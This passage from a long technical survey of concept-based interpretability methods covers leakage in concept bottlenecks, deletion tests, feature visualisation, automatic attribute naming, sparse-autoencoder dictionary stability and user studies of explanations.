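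They also prove an upper bound on the additivity error for curved read-outs. With a nonlinear decoder, this bound was far too loose to be useful, since the combined bound was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual attribution error.

#### What the bounds leave open

An average error can hide rare failures. For example, a root-mean-square error of 0.3 could mean that the explanation matches the model exactly on 99 inputs out of 100 and is off by 3.0 on the other one.

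The bounds also don't show whether the attributes are meaningful. In the truck example, image A has a wheels activation of 2.0 and a cargo-bed activation of 0.5, which contribute 3.0 and 1.0 to the score, for a total of 4.0. An analyst could replace them with their sum, 2.5, and their difference, 1.5. With weights of 1.75 and −0.25, the new contributions are 4.375 and −0.375, which give the same total. The reconstruction is just as good, but nobody would recognise "wheels minus cargo bed" in a picture. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of attributes needs separate evaluation.

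### Leakage

A concept bottleneck model passes its attribute values straight to the read-out, so it has no reconstruction error. If the read-out is linear, the contributions are also exact. The explanations can still mislead because of leakage, where the values carry information that the attributes' names don't describe.

Most bottlenecks use soft values, such as probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives "wheels" a value of 0.90 for trucks and 0.95 for cars. A person would read both as "wheels present", but the read-out can use the difference to tell trucks from cars.

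Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by reducing the knee x-ray model to one attribute at a time. A model that received only the true value of that attribute predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the attribute. The jointly trained bottlenecks, which had to predict the attribute from the x-ray, had lower errors of 0.44 to 0.50. They could only do this by encoding other information about the grade in the single value. Training the two parts separately brought the errors much closer to those of the model given the true value, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only safe option.

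Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to predict two attributes of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true values of both attributes were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. This is possible because a soft value depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

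A model's labelled values can carry information about an unlabelled attribute even when the model has an extra value available for that attribute. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in an artificial task with three independent attributes, two of them labelled. The extra value didn't reliably come to represent the third.

#### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by asking how much more a predicted attribute reveals about the label than the true attribute does. Their concepts-task leakage score is

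CTL = I(predicted value; label) / H(label) − I(true value; label) / H(label)

or zero if the result is negative. H is the uncertainty about the label, and I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the value is known. If the true value of "wheels" removes 20% of the uncertainty and the predicted value removes 50%, the score is 0.3. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much extra information the attributes carry about one another.

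Parisini and colleagues also found two models that gave the same labels for different reasons. Both were bottlenecks trained on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted the attributes and the labels with 100% accuracy, to three decimal places. They differed only in how strongly training penalised wrong attributes. When the predicted attributes were replaced with the true ones, one model did as well as a read-out trained on true values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The leakage scores also distinguished the two models.

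Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage increased when training put little weight on the attributes, when the attributes left out something the task needed, and when the values could hold more detail than the labels. It also usually increased when a linear read-out had to learn a nonlinear task. This may explain why corrections helped Koh and colleagues' x-ray model less when it had a linear read-out.

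Another measure, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), takes the attributes whose true values are least related to the label and checks whether their predicted values are more closely related to the label than they should be. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

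A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* compared four designs and found a concepts-task leakage score of 0.0017 for an energy-based model, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image, so information about the label doesn't need to leak through its attributes.

#### Removing leakage

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each attribute to "present" or "absent" before passing it to the read-out. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft values gave high accuracy on tasks where the attributes were useless by design, and rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%. But rounding may not remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no attributes could capture a surprising amount of information about simple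 images.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training only requires each value to include information about its attribute, not to exclude other information. They add a penalty that pulls the value towards a fixed target, 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. With this penalty, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 for trucks and cars would increase the model's training loss.

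To test this, they measured how much the values revealed about properties that the attribute labels left out. These are their results for an ordinary bottleneck and for the strongest penalty:

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
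| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the attributes contain little information about the object's shape, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from information missing from its explanations. The penalty revealed this by lowering accuracy, but on CIFAR-10's photographs it removed little of the hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a failure, since the model still predicted the attributes almost as accurately.

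#### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against this remedy because real sets of attributes are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the attributes lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting an attribute. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that penalises wrong label predictions when the model receives the true attributes.

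A model tested on birds used 22 named attributes and 500 extra unnamed values. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with only the named attributes. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, and correcting the attributes improved the first model's answers. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five attributes with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points.

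These results show that leakage needn't ruin corrections. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because much of the gain in accuracy must come from information outside the 22 named attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same attributes would explain no more and would be much less accurate. This is a good argument for using the leaky model, provided its users know the explanation is partial.

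The two sides also disagree about what successful corrections prove. Parisini and colleagues examined models that represent each attribute with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The models had been trained with corrections, and on two of five datasets the list that matched the true answer carried more information about the label than the other list. A correction could therefore improve the prediction partly by selecting the more informative list. Espinosa Zarlenga's own results also call for caution, because an ordinary network trained with his extra loss, but with no loss for predicting attributes, responded well to corrections too.

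Leakage matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy attributes such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the attributes, so the model may encode information about spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

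### Attributes that respond to the wrong region

An attribute can also be misleading because the model predicts it from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for the attributes that concept bottleneck models predict in images of birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that a model could predict an attribute of a bird's bill without relying on the bill.

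The labels may partly explain these results. In these experiments, every training picture of a species had the same attribute labels, so a model could learn "leg colour" by recognising the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) objects that without tests on individually labelled pictures, people may wrongly conclude that bottlenecks can't learn the right regions. The heat maps may also be wrong, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge.

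Aysel and colleagues measured the problem in a bottleneck that uses CAVs from a frozen network as its attributes. The attribute that contributed most was present in only 55% of the pictures in which the model identified the bird correctly. For example, the attribute that contributed most for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat".

They then checked whether the most active twelfth of each attribute's map contained the centre of the relevant body part. It did for 13.3% of the leading attributes, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed region of the same size. The most active half of the picture contained the centre for 59%, compared with 50% for a random half.

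Heat maps are also post-hoc explanations, so a more direct test is to change the picture. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) cover part of the picture and record how much each attribute's value changes. Covering the leg should change "leg colour" a lot, while covering the tail should hardly change it. They found that many models in practical use fail such tests, even when the training data contain no shortcut that would reward using other parts of the picture.

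Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage, where an attribute's value carries extra information. They test whether irrelevant parts of the picture can change that value. A wheels attribute that responds to the road instead fails as an explanation even if it contains no hidden information about the label.

### Importance metrics and deletion tests

Some importance metrics compare an explanation with what people expect. Aysel and colleagues check whether the read-out's weights match human labels, for instance whether "black eye" has a high weight for species with black eyes. The score runs from −1 to 1, and "black eye" scored −0.63. The weights are part of this model's calculation, so the explanation can report them correctly even when the score is low. A low score suggests that the attribute doesn't match its name, or that the model uses it in a way people wouldn't.

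A metric like this can make a worse explanation look more sensible. When Aysel and colleagues ranked attributes by activation alone, ignoring the weights, the top attribute was present in 85% of correctly classified pictures, compared with 55% when they ranked by contribution.

Deletion tests, like the one on FaCT, compare an explanation with the model's behaviour instead. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with no attributes and adding the most important first. In the example of the two truck models, deleting "road" wouldn't change model A's answer, so the test would show that B's explanation is false.

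The result of a deletion test applies only to the model being tested. Kůr and colleagues define deletion on the rebuilt model *f*ₐ, so an attribute's importance there may differ from its importance in the original model. Deleting one attribute at a time can also miss attributes that substitute for each other, such as the wheels and cargo bed in the example that uses the larger of two activations.

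A deeper problem is that deletion can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Suppose a tester covers a truck's wheels with a grey rectangle and the truck score falls by 0.6. The unfamiliar rectangle could itself have lowered the score. If covering an equal area of sky lowers the score by 0.5, most of the 0.6 fall probably has nothing to do with the wheels.

The same thing can happen in a hidden layer, for example when ICS subtracts an attribute. Setting "wheels" to zero while leaving every other attribute at the level typical of a truck may produce a combination that no real picture would. This may be why FaCT's accuracy collapsed when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted its always-active attributes.

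Raman and colleagues deal with this by using changes of different severity. In the most severe test, they search for the change outside an attribute's region that alters its value most, which can produce pictures that would never occur. Masking is milder because it covers only part of the picture. In the most realistic test, they compare real pictures in which the attribute has the same true value and find the largest difference in the model's predicted value. But real pictures differ in many ways at once, so this test can't show which part of the picture caused the difference.

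## How the meaning of a learnt attribute is established

Knowing that attribute 17 added 3.0 to a truck score helps only someone who knows what attribute 17 represents. To determine what makes its activation rise, most methods find or create inputs for which the activation is high.

### The most activating pictures

The simplest method is to sort a dataset by the attribute's activation and look at the pictures with the highest values, known as maximally activating samples. Parekh and colleagues start this way in FLINT, taking the three training pictures with the highest activation from each class in which the attribute is relevant.

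Sometimes the top pictures for an attribute are enough to show what it means. For two attributes relevant to the handwritten digit 1, they clearly showed vertical strokes and diagonal strokes. Photographs are harder to interpret because they contain so much. The top pictures for one CIFAR-10 attribute all showed white dogs, so the attribute could have stood for white fur, dogs' faces or something else.

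FLINT therefore alters the pictures to exaggerate whatever the attribute detects. Ordinary activation maximisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. FLINT's version, activation maximisation with partial initialisation, starts from a faint copy of a real picture instead. It looks for the picture *x* that maximises

λ₁φⱼ(*x*) − λ₂TV(*x*) − λ₃Bo(*x*)

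Here φⱼ(*x*) is the activation of attribute *j*. TV (total variation) grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it discourages speckle. Bo penalises pixel values outside the normal range, and the three λs weight the three terms.

Suppose an attribute detects ears, and a drawing shows ears and a body, both with a brightness of 1. The faint copy dims both to 0.1. Only brightening the ears raises the attribute's activation, so the procedure restores the ears and leaves the body faint. Starting from a trace of the ears makes the search easier than starting from noise.

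For the white dogs, the procedure strengthened the area around the eyes and nose. For an attribute whose top pictures were high-heeled sandals, it showed a thin diagonal stroke surrounded by empty space.

One attribute for sketches was relevant to both "dog" and "lion". The altered drawings contained very similar strokes in both classes, but they formed the ears and mouth of the dogs and the mane of the lions. The attribute detects a pattern of lines that can depict different body parts, so neither "ears" nor "mane" is the right name. A user who looked only at dogs would have named it wrongly, so a shared attribute is worth examining in every class that uses it.

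Users can apply the same procedure to a local explanation by starting from a faint copy of the picture they want explained. The results usually resemble those for the class, but they are hard to read on large photographs. In later work, Parekh and colleagues show FLINT's altered picture for an attribute that responds to yellow heads. The picture consists of repeated patterns in which a yellow head is hard to make out.

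### Pictures in which the attribute mattered

A strongly active attribute may have little effect on the model's output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore prefer relevance maximisation, which sorts pictures by the attribute's relevance to the output instead of its activation.

Suppose a "wheels" attribute has an activation of 3.0 in a picture of a wall clock and 2.0 in a picture of a truck. If its weight is 0.1 for "clock" and 1.5 for "truck", it contributes 0.3 to the clock's score and 3.0 to the truck's. Sorting the pictures by activation puts the clock first, but sorting them by relevance puts the truck first.

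With a linear read-out and a single class, the two orders would be the same, because the same weight applies to every picture. They can differ when the pictures come from several classes, or when the attribute is in an earlier layer, where its effect depends on what else is active.

The user also has to decide how to combine a channel's values across the picture. Adding the values up favours pictures where the pattern appears in many places. Taking the largest value favours pictures with one strong instance of the pattern, which may be too small to recognise easily.

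For the channels that responded to the watermark on the safe, the most activating pictures suggested white strokes in general, and only the most relevant pictures suggested written characters.

The puma's whiskers showed that even "written characters" is an incomplete description. Relevance depends on the class, so the same channel can have different reference pictures for each class. A careful user needs both the most activating pictures, which show what a channel responds to, and the most relevant ones, which show what the model uses it for.

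### Turning an attribute up and down

Parekh and colleagues designed VisCoIN in 2024 so that a user could change one attribute and watch the picture change. It uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures from a list of numbers called a latent vector. As in FLINT, a small network computes the attributes Φ(*x*) from a classifier's hidden layers. A second network, Ω, translates them into a latent vector, from which the generator *G* produces a picture:

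new picture = *G*(Ω(Φ(*x*)))

The classifier and generator stay fixed while the other parts are trained. Training favours generated pictures that match the original pixel by pixel, look similar to it and get the same label from the classifier. The user then multiplies one attribute's activation by a number λ, leaves the others unchanged and generates the picture again. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the original as closely as the system can, 0 removes the attribute and 4 exaggerates it. In pictures of a bronzed cowbird, for example, increasing one attribute's activation enlarged the bird's red eye.

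The table compares VisCoIN with FLINT on two tasks, classifying faces as young or old and identifying 200 species of bird:

| Measure | Faces, FLINT | Faces, VisCoIN | Birds, FLINT | Birds, VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 87.7% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 30.5 | 8.6 | 53.2 | 15.9 |
| Consistency of changes | 82.6% | 85.5% | 72.6% | 85.0% |
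| Fall in probability after removal | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.004 | 0.251 |

VisCoIN matched the ordinary classifier's accuracy on faces and fell short of it by 1.1 percentage points on birds and 2.4 on car models.

To measure consistency, Parekh and colleagues generated pairs of pictures, one with an attribute set high and one with it set to zero. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart and tested it on new pairs. If raising the attribute has the same effect in every picture, the classifier should easily beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

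The last row reports a test of whether the relevant attributes contain information that affects the prediction. Parekh and colleagues removed every attribute with a relevance above 0.1, regenerated the picture and recorded the median fall in the predicted class's probability. When they removed the same number of random attributes instead, the median fall was only about 0.03.

The test may be unfair to FLINT, which scored only 0.004 on birds. FLINT's decoder wasn't built to produce realistic photographs, so its interpreter might not recognise the bird in the redrawn picture even before anything is removed. The bird's probability would then already be low and could fall only slightly further. On faces the two methods were close, and FLINT did slightly better when only attributes with a relevance above 0.2 were removed.

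Changing one attribute can alter several features of a picture. Raising one of VisCoIN's face attributes, for example, produced both a squint and a beard. The attribute might cover both, or the generator might have added one because it often accompanied the other in its training photographs, and the user can't tell which. Parekh and colleagues found the pictures reliable up to a λ of 3 or 4, but larger changes may make the latent vector too unusual for the generator to handle well.

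### Automatic names

A dictionary of thousands of attributes is too large to inspect by hand, so researchers also use other models to name the attributes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues apply an existing method, CLIP-Dissect, to FaCT. CLIP-Dissect compares an attribute's activations across many pictures with how well CLIP matches each word in a list of common English words to the same pictures. It then names the attribute after the word with the most similar pattern.

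They tried this on six attributes from the basketball picture that FaCT labelled "volleyball", and got the names "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". After looking at the pictures, the researchers had described the "rugby" attribute as a person in a sports shirt and the "flexible" one as limbs. The two names are related to those descriptions but would mislead anyone who saw only the words, even though each was the best of three suggestions. A fixed vocabulary may also lack a suitable word, as it probably would for the strokes shared by dogs' ears and lions' manes.

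A language model can read passages that activate a text attribute and write a description of the attribute, which researchers can then test on new passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored descriptions by how well they separated 100 passages that activated an attribute from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. One attribute's description, percent signs in numerical values, scored 0.95. Another's, "punctuation marks", scored 0.49, which is about the score expected from guessing.

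Including passages that don't activate an attribute is better than showing only its top examples, because they can reveal that the attribute's name is too broad. For example, if an attribute responds only to trucks, all its top pictures fit the name "vehicle", and only the cars and buses that fail to activate it show that the name is wrong.

But a good description doesn't prove that the model learnt the attribute. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite earlier work in which dictionaries built from language models with random weights still received plausible descriptions. Such models have learnt nothing, so Gerasimov and colleagues recommend caution about treating a readable attribute as a real unit of the model.

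### Measuring consistency without a name

An attribute can respond to the same kind of thing in every picture even if nobody has a word for it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this consistency with the C²-score, which uses DINOv2, a vision model whose features work well for matching corresponding parts of different pictures.

The calculation starts with DINOv2's features at every pixel. It averages them over the picture, giving each pixel a weight equal to its share of the attribute's activation. The result is a list of numbers, *E*, that describes whatever the attribute responded to in that picture. The next step compares these lists across all pairs of different pictures, *I* and *J*:

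consistency = Σ *S*(*I*) × *S*(*J*) × cos(*E*(*I*), *E*(*J*))

*S* is each picture's share of the attribute's total activation, so pictures that activate it strongly count for more. The cosine is close to 1 for similar lists and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose three pictures activate an attribute equally, two because of wheels and one because of a clock. If the cosine is 0.8 between the two wheels and 0.1 between each wheel and the clock, the consistency is 0.22. If all three pictures showed wheels and the cosine was 0.8 for every pair, the consistency would be 0.53.

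The last step subtracts the consistency of a made-up attribute that responds to random parts of each picture. Across all of ImageNet this baseline is close to zero, but within a single class it averages 0.40, because pictures of the same thing look alike. Without the subtraction, a class-specific dictionary such as CRAFT's would look more consistent than it is.

In a late layer of a ResNet-50, the network's plain channels averaged a C²-score of 0.09, while FaCT's attributes scored 0.37. This is good evidence for learning a dictionary instead of treating each channel as an attribute. The score also agreed with human judgement to some extent. When 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the attributes were, every volunteer's ranking correlated positively with the score's, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them.

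An older measure of consistency checks whether an attribute's map overlaps with parts that people have outlined. This fails when nobody has outlined the relevant part. One standard collection, for example, has no labels for ships' masts or motorcyclists' helmets. Using DINOv2 removes the need for such labels, but the score then depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity. A channel that responds to both fox ears and church tops might score badly even if it consistently detects triangles. The test also covers only the 5% of pictures that activate an attribute most strongly (or the top ten, if that is more), so an attribute could score well and still respond to unrelated things when its activation is weaker.

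### Visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested feature visualisations, the pictures that activation maximisation produces.

Researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They replaced a unit that responded to feathers with a small circuit containing a detector that could tell photographs from artificial visualisations with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passed on the signal for feathers when the input was a photograph, and the signal from a unit for doughnuts when it was a visualisation. Anyone who visualised the new unit would therefore see doughnuts, although it responded to feathers in photographs.

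Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network look nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from a regulator.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks may rarely be sabotaged in this way, so they also tested an unaltered network. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of these activations on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 of two from different classes. Through about the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the cat visualisation was about as unlike a cat photograph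 as a picture of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Visualisations also have a mathematical limit, because they show roughly where an activation peaks, which reveals little about its value elsewhere. Two attributes could peak at the same picture of a wheel even if one is high for all wheels and the other is near zero for all wheels except that one. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing an activation's highest and lowest points isn't enough to reliably tell even which of the two its value for a new input is closer to.

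FLINT's altered pictures start from real ones, which may keep them closer to what the network normally processes. But they still show only peaks in the attribute's activation, and three peaks don't determine its values elsewhere. VisCoIN is more informative because it shows users several levels of an attribute, although a generator produces the pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form ideas about an attribute, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too. Even real examples aren't completely reliable, since other researchers have found ways to manipulate which ones rank highest. It is better to confirm an idea by editing a real picture and seeing whether the activation changes, as Raman and colleagues did by covering parts of birds.

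### Dictionaries that change between runs

Even a well-tested name is of limited use if the attribute disappears when someone retrains the dictionary. Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. They paired each attribute in one dictionary with its best match in another, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. The pair had to meet this threshold both for the directions used to detect the attribute and for those used to write it back into the model.

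In a dictionary of 131,000 attributes from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. For a smaller dictionary from a much smaller model, 42% were shared between two runs. About 35% of the attributes in a typical dictionary from that smaller model had no counterpart in any of eight others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some attributes without a counterpart had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. Any single dictionary is therefore likely to miss attributes that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is useful for dividing up a model's activity but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

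Attributes learnt from image models also vary between runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured stability as the average cosine between the best-matched attributes of two dictionaries. A standard sparse autoencoder scored 0.54. The second most important attribute for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. Two auditors using the same method on the same model could therefore give different reasons for the same label.

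#### How much the unstable attributes matter

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 attributes on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an attribute reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The 75% average is much higher than 30%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the attributes' writing directions.

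They then removed attributes to see which ones mattered. To make the comparison fair, they removed four times as many unstable attributes as stable ones, because unstable attributes are active less often. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction of the layer and GPT-2's next-word predictions far less.

The unstable attributes also tended to represent superficial features of text, such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable attributes. GPT-5 classified attributes as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

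Many of the unstable attributes seem to be different descriptions of the same activity. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The last direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the first three, so it matches none of them, although it is an equal mixture of all three. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable attributes from different runs occupied much the same region of the layer, even though the individual directions differed.

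These results suggest training several dictionaries and trusting only the attributes that recur. However, an auditor looking for shortcuts could then discard the attribute they need, because a shortcut such as a watermark is a rare surface pattern, similar to what unstable attributes represent in text.

#### Making dictionaries more stable

Fel and colleagues improve stability by tying the dictionary to real data. They group the model's hidden-layer values into 32,000 clusters and require each attribute's direction to be close to a weighted average of the cluster centres:

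*D* = *WC* + Λ

*D* is the dictionary and *C* contains the centres. The weights in *W* can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each attribute. Λ allows a small adjustment. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4), an attribute could lie at (1, 3) but not at (−3, 1), which is far from anything the model produced.

This raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, and the dictionary still accounted for 89.3% of the variation in the hidden-layer values, compared with 89.5% for the standard dictionary. Methods related to NMF were just as stable but accounted for only 55% to 67%. Some of the improvement may come from the published code starting each attribute at a cluster centre, since runs that share the same centres would begin in the same place.

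The new dictionaries also did better in a test with a known answer. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own attribute. The best attribute for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 94% to 96%, depending on the vision model, compared with 81% to 83% for the standard dictionary. This test matters more than stability, because a method could be stable and still make the same mistake every time.

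Gerasimov and colleagues instead combine several ordinary dictionaries. They merge the duplicates, estimate how often each attribute recurs, and use those that recur most often to initialize a new dictionary, which they then train briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the layer almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable attributes. The extra training made some attributes less stable, which suggests that the less stable directions carry some useful information.

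Other methods change the training. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the direction that detects an attribute and the direction that writes it back are learnt separately. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each pair together, which leaves fewer ways for two training runs to diverge. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the size of the weights for the same purpose.

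FaCT could use any of these dictionaries. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's existing dictionaries using Fel and colleagues' measure and got scores of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one. Those dictionaries differed in how many attributes could be active at once, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from a test that changes only the seed.

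## Whether people understand the model better

An explanation can be faithful, with attributes that mean the same thing in every picture, and still be useless to the person reading it. Testing whether it is useful requires experiments with people. Some experiments test whether people can tell what an attribute represents (recognition), and others test whether people can predict the model's output (simulatability). A few test whether people make better decisions when they work with the model.

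Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on another. A user might correctly name an attribute "wheels" and still not know whether the model will recognise a truck whose wheels are hidden by snow. A user who can predict the model's answers might still follow them when they are wrong.

### Recognising an attribute

Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people about ten attributes that FLINT had learnt from sketches. For each attribute, respondents saw the three sketches that activated it most in each relevant class, along with versions altered to exaggerate what the attribute detects. They then read a description and said whether it matched the patterns. The researchers wrote the descriptions and made 40% of them deliberately wrong, but kept these related to the classes shown so that the mistakes weren't obvious.

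When the description was correct, respondents agreed with it in 77.5% of their answers, disagreed in 12.5% and chose "don't know" in 10%. When it was false, they rejected it in 83.7% of their answers and accepted it in 8.8%. The false descriptions are a valuable control, because without them a respondent who agreed with every description would have appeared to understand the model.

But agreeing with a supplied description is much easier than coming up with one. Someone who sees the same strokes in dogs' ears and lions' manes might accept "curved strokes", "ears and manes" or "the outline of a furry head". Respondents saw only one description per attribute, so their agreement doesn't show that it was the best one. They also saw only sketches that strongly activated the attribute, which makes it hard to notice when a description is too broad. Finally, they didn't have to predict what the model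 would do.

De Santis and colleagues gave people the harder task of naming attributes themselves. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about the team's own model and half about BotCL, an earlier model that also learns attributes without labels. In some questions, participants described a set of pictures in one or two words, or typed "no pattern" if they couldn't. In others, they tried to pick the one picture out of five that didn't belong, or another picture that belonged with a set of four.

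With the newer model's attributes, participants found the odd one out up to 25 percentage points more often and chose the matching picture up to 64 points more often. The names they gave an attribute were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a similarity scale. These are the largest gaps across several image collections, so the typical advantage was smaller.

People can pass an odd-one-out test without identifying the attribute. In one example from the study, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a participant could choose it for either reason. Naming the attribute is a stricter test, but people can agree on a name and all be wrong. For example, most people shown only the top pictures would probably have called FLINT's eyes-and-nose attribute "white dog".

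Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used an odd-one-out test for text in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They tested ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 attributes without labels and predicts from them alone. Participants saw four examples and chose the one that didn't fit. With ECO-Concept's attributes, they were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the collection of texts, compared with 25% for guessing.

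Participants scored higher with ECO-Concept than with three other methods on all seven collections, but the lead varied a lot. On beer reviews, they scored 75% with ECO-Concept and 63% with the next best method. On citations from scientific papers, the scores were 70% and 68%.

#### Ratings with and without maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable FaCT's attributes were. They sampled 100 attributes from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and added 30 plain channels from each layer for comparison. Volunteers saw the ten pictures that most activated each attribute, with maps of the pixels responsible.

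To test whether the maps helped, the researchers also made a version of each FaCT attribute without maps. No volunteer saw both versions of the same attribute. The researchers split the 460 resulting questions among ten groups of volunteers, so only about four people rated each question.

Volunteers rated FaCT's attributes much higher than the channels in both layers. Maps raised the ratings of early-layer attributes by about half a point on average. The gain was 3 points for an attribute that responded to a kind of background and 2.5 for one that responded to upward-facing curves. Maps help most in early layers, probably because an attribute there may respond to a small detail in a busy picture.

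But the half-point gain probably overstates how much the maps help, because the published comparison covers only attributes that scored 2.5 or less without them. With about four raters each, some of those attributes will have scored low by chance, and a new group of raters would probably have scored them higher even if the maps had no effect.

The ratings are also self-reported. A volunteer could give an attribute 5 out of 5 and be mistaken about what it represents, since nobody had to name it. Zhang and colleagues' matching test of ICE doesn't have this weakness.

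### Predicting the model's output

Schrouff and colleagues tested simulatability with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Participants looked at 40 pictures and guessed whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". They also gave their own label. Schrouff's team picked the pictures by hand from the internet and included awkward cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

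Everyone received the list of 1,000 possible labels, some training pictures, the model's overall accuracy (77.9%), its success rate on zebras (92%) and three example predictions. The control group of 27 people received nothing else. A second group of 28 also saw a global explanation made with integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). The explanation showed how much six attributes, including "animal", "striped" and "savannah", contributed across many zebra pictures, and included a short written summary. The other 23 people saw all this plus the six attributes' scores for the picture in question.

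The table shows the share of correct guesses. A picture counts as ambiguous if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on its label.

| Pictures | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Model agreed with people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Ambiguous | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Model disagreed with people | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

(The figures are a little inconsistent. Given the number of pictures of each kind, the last column should average about 0.78, not 0.82.)

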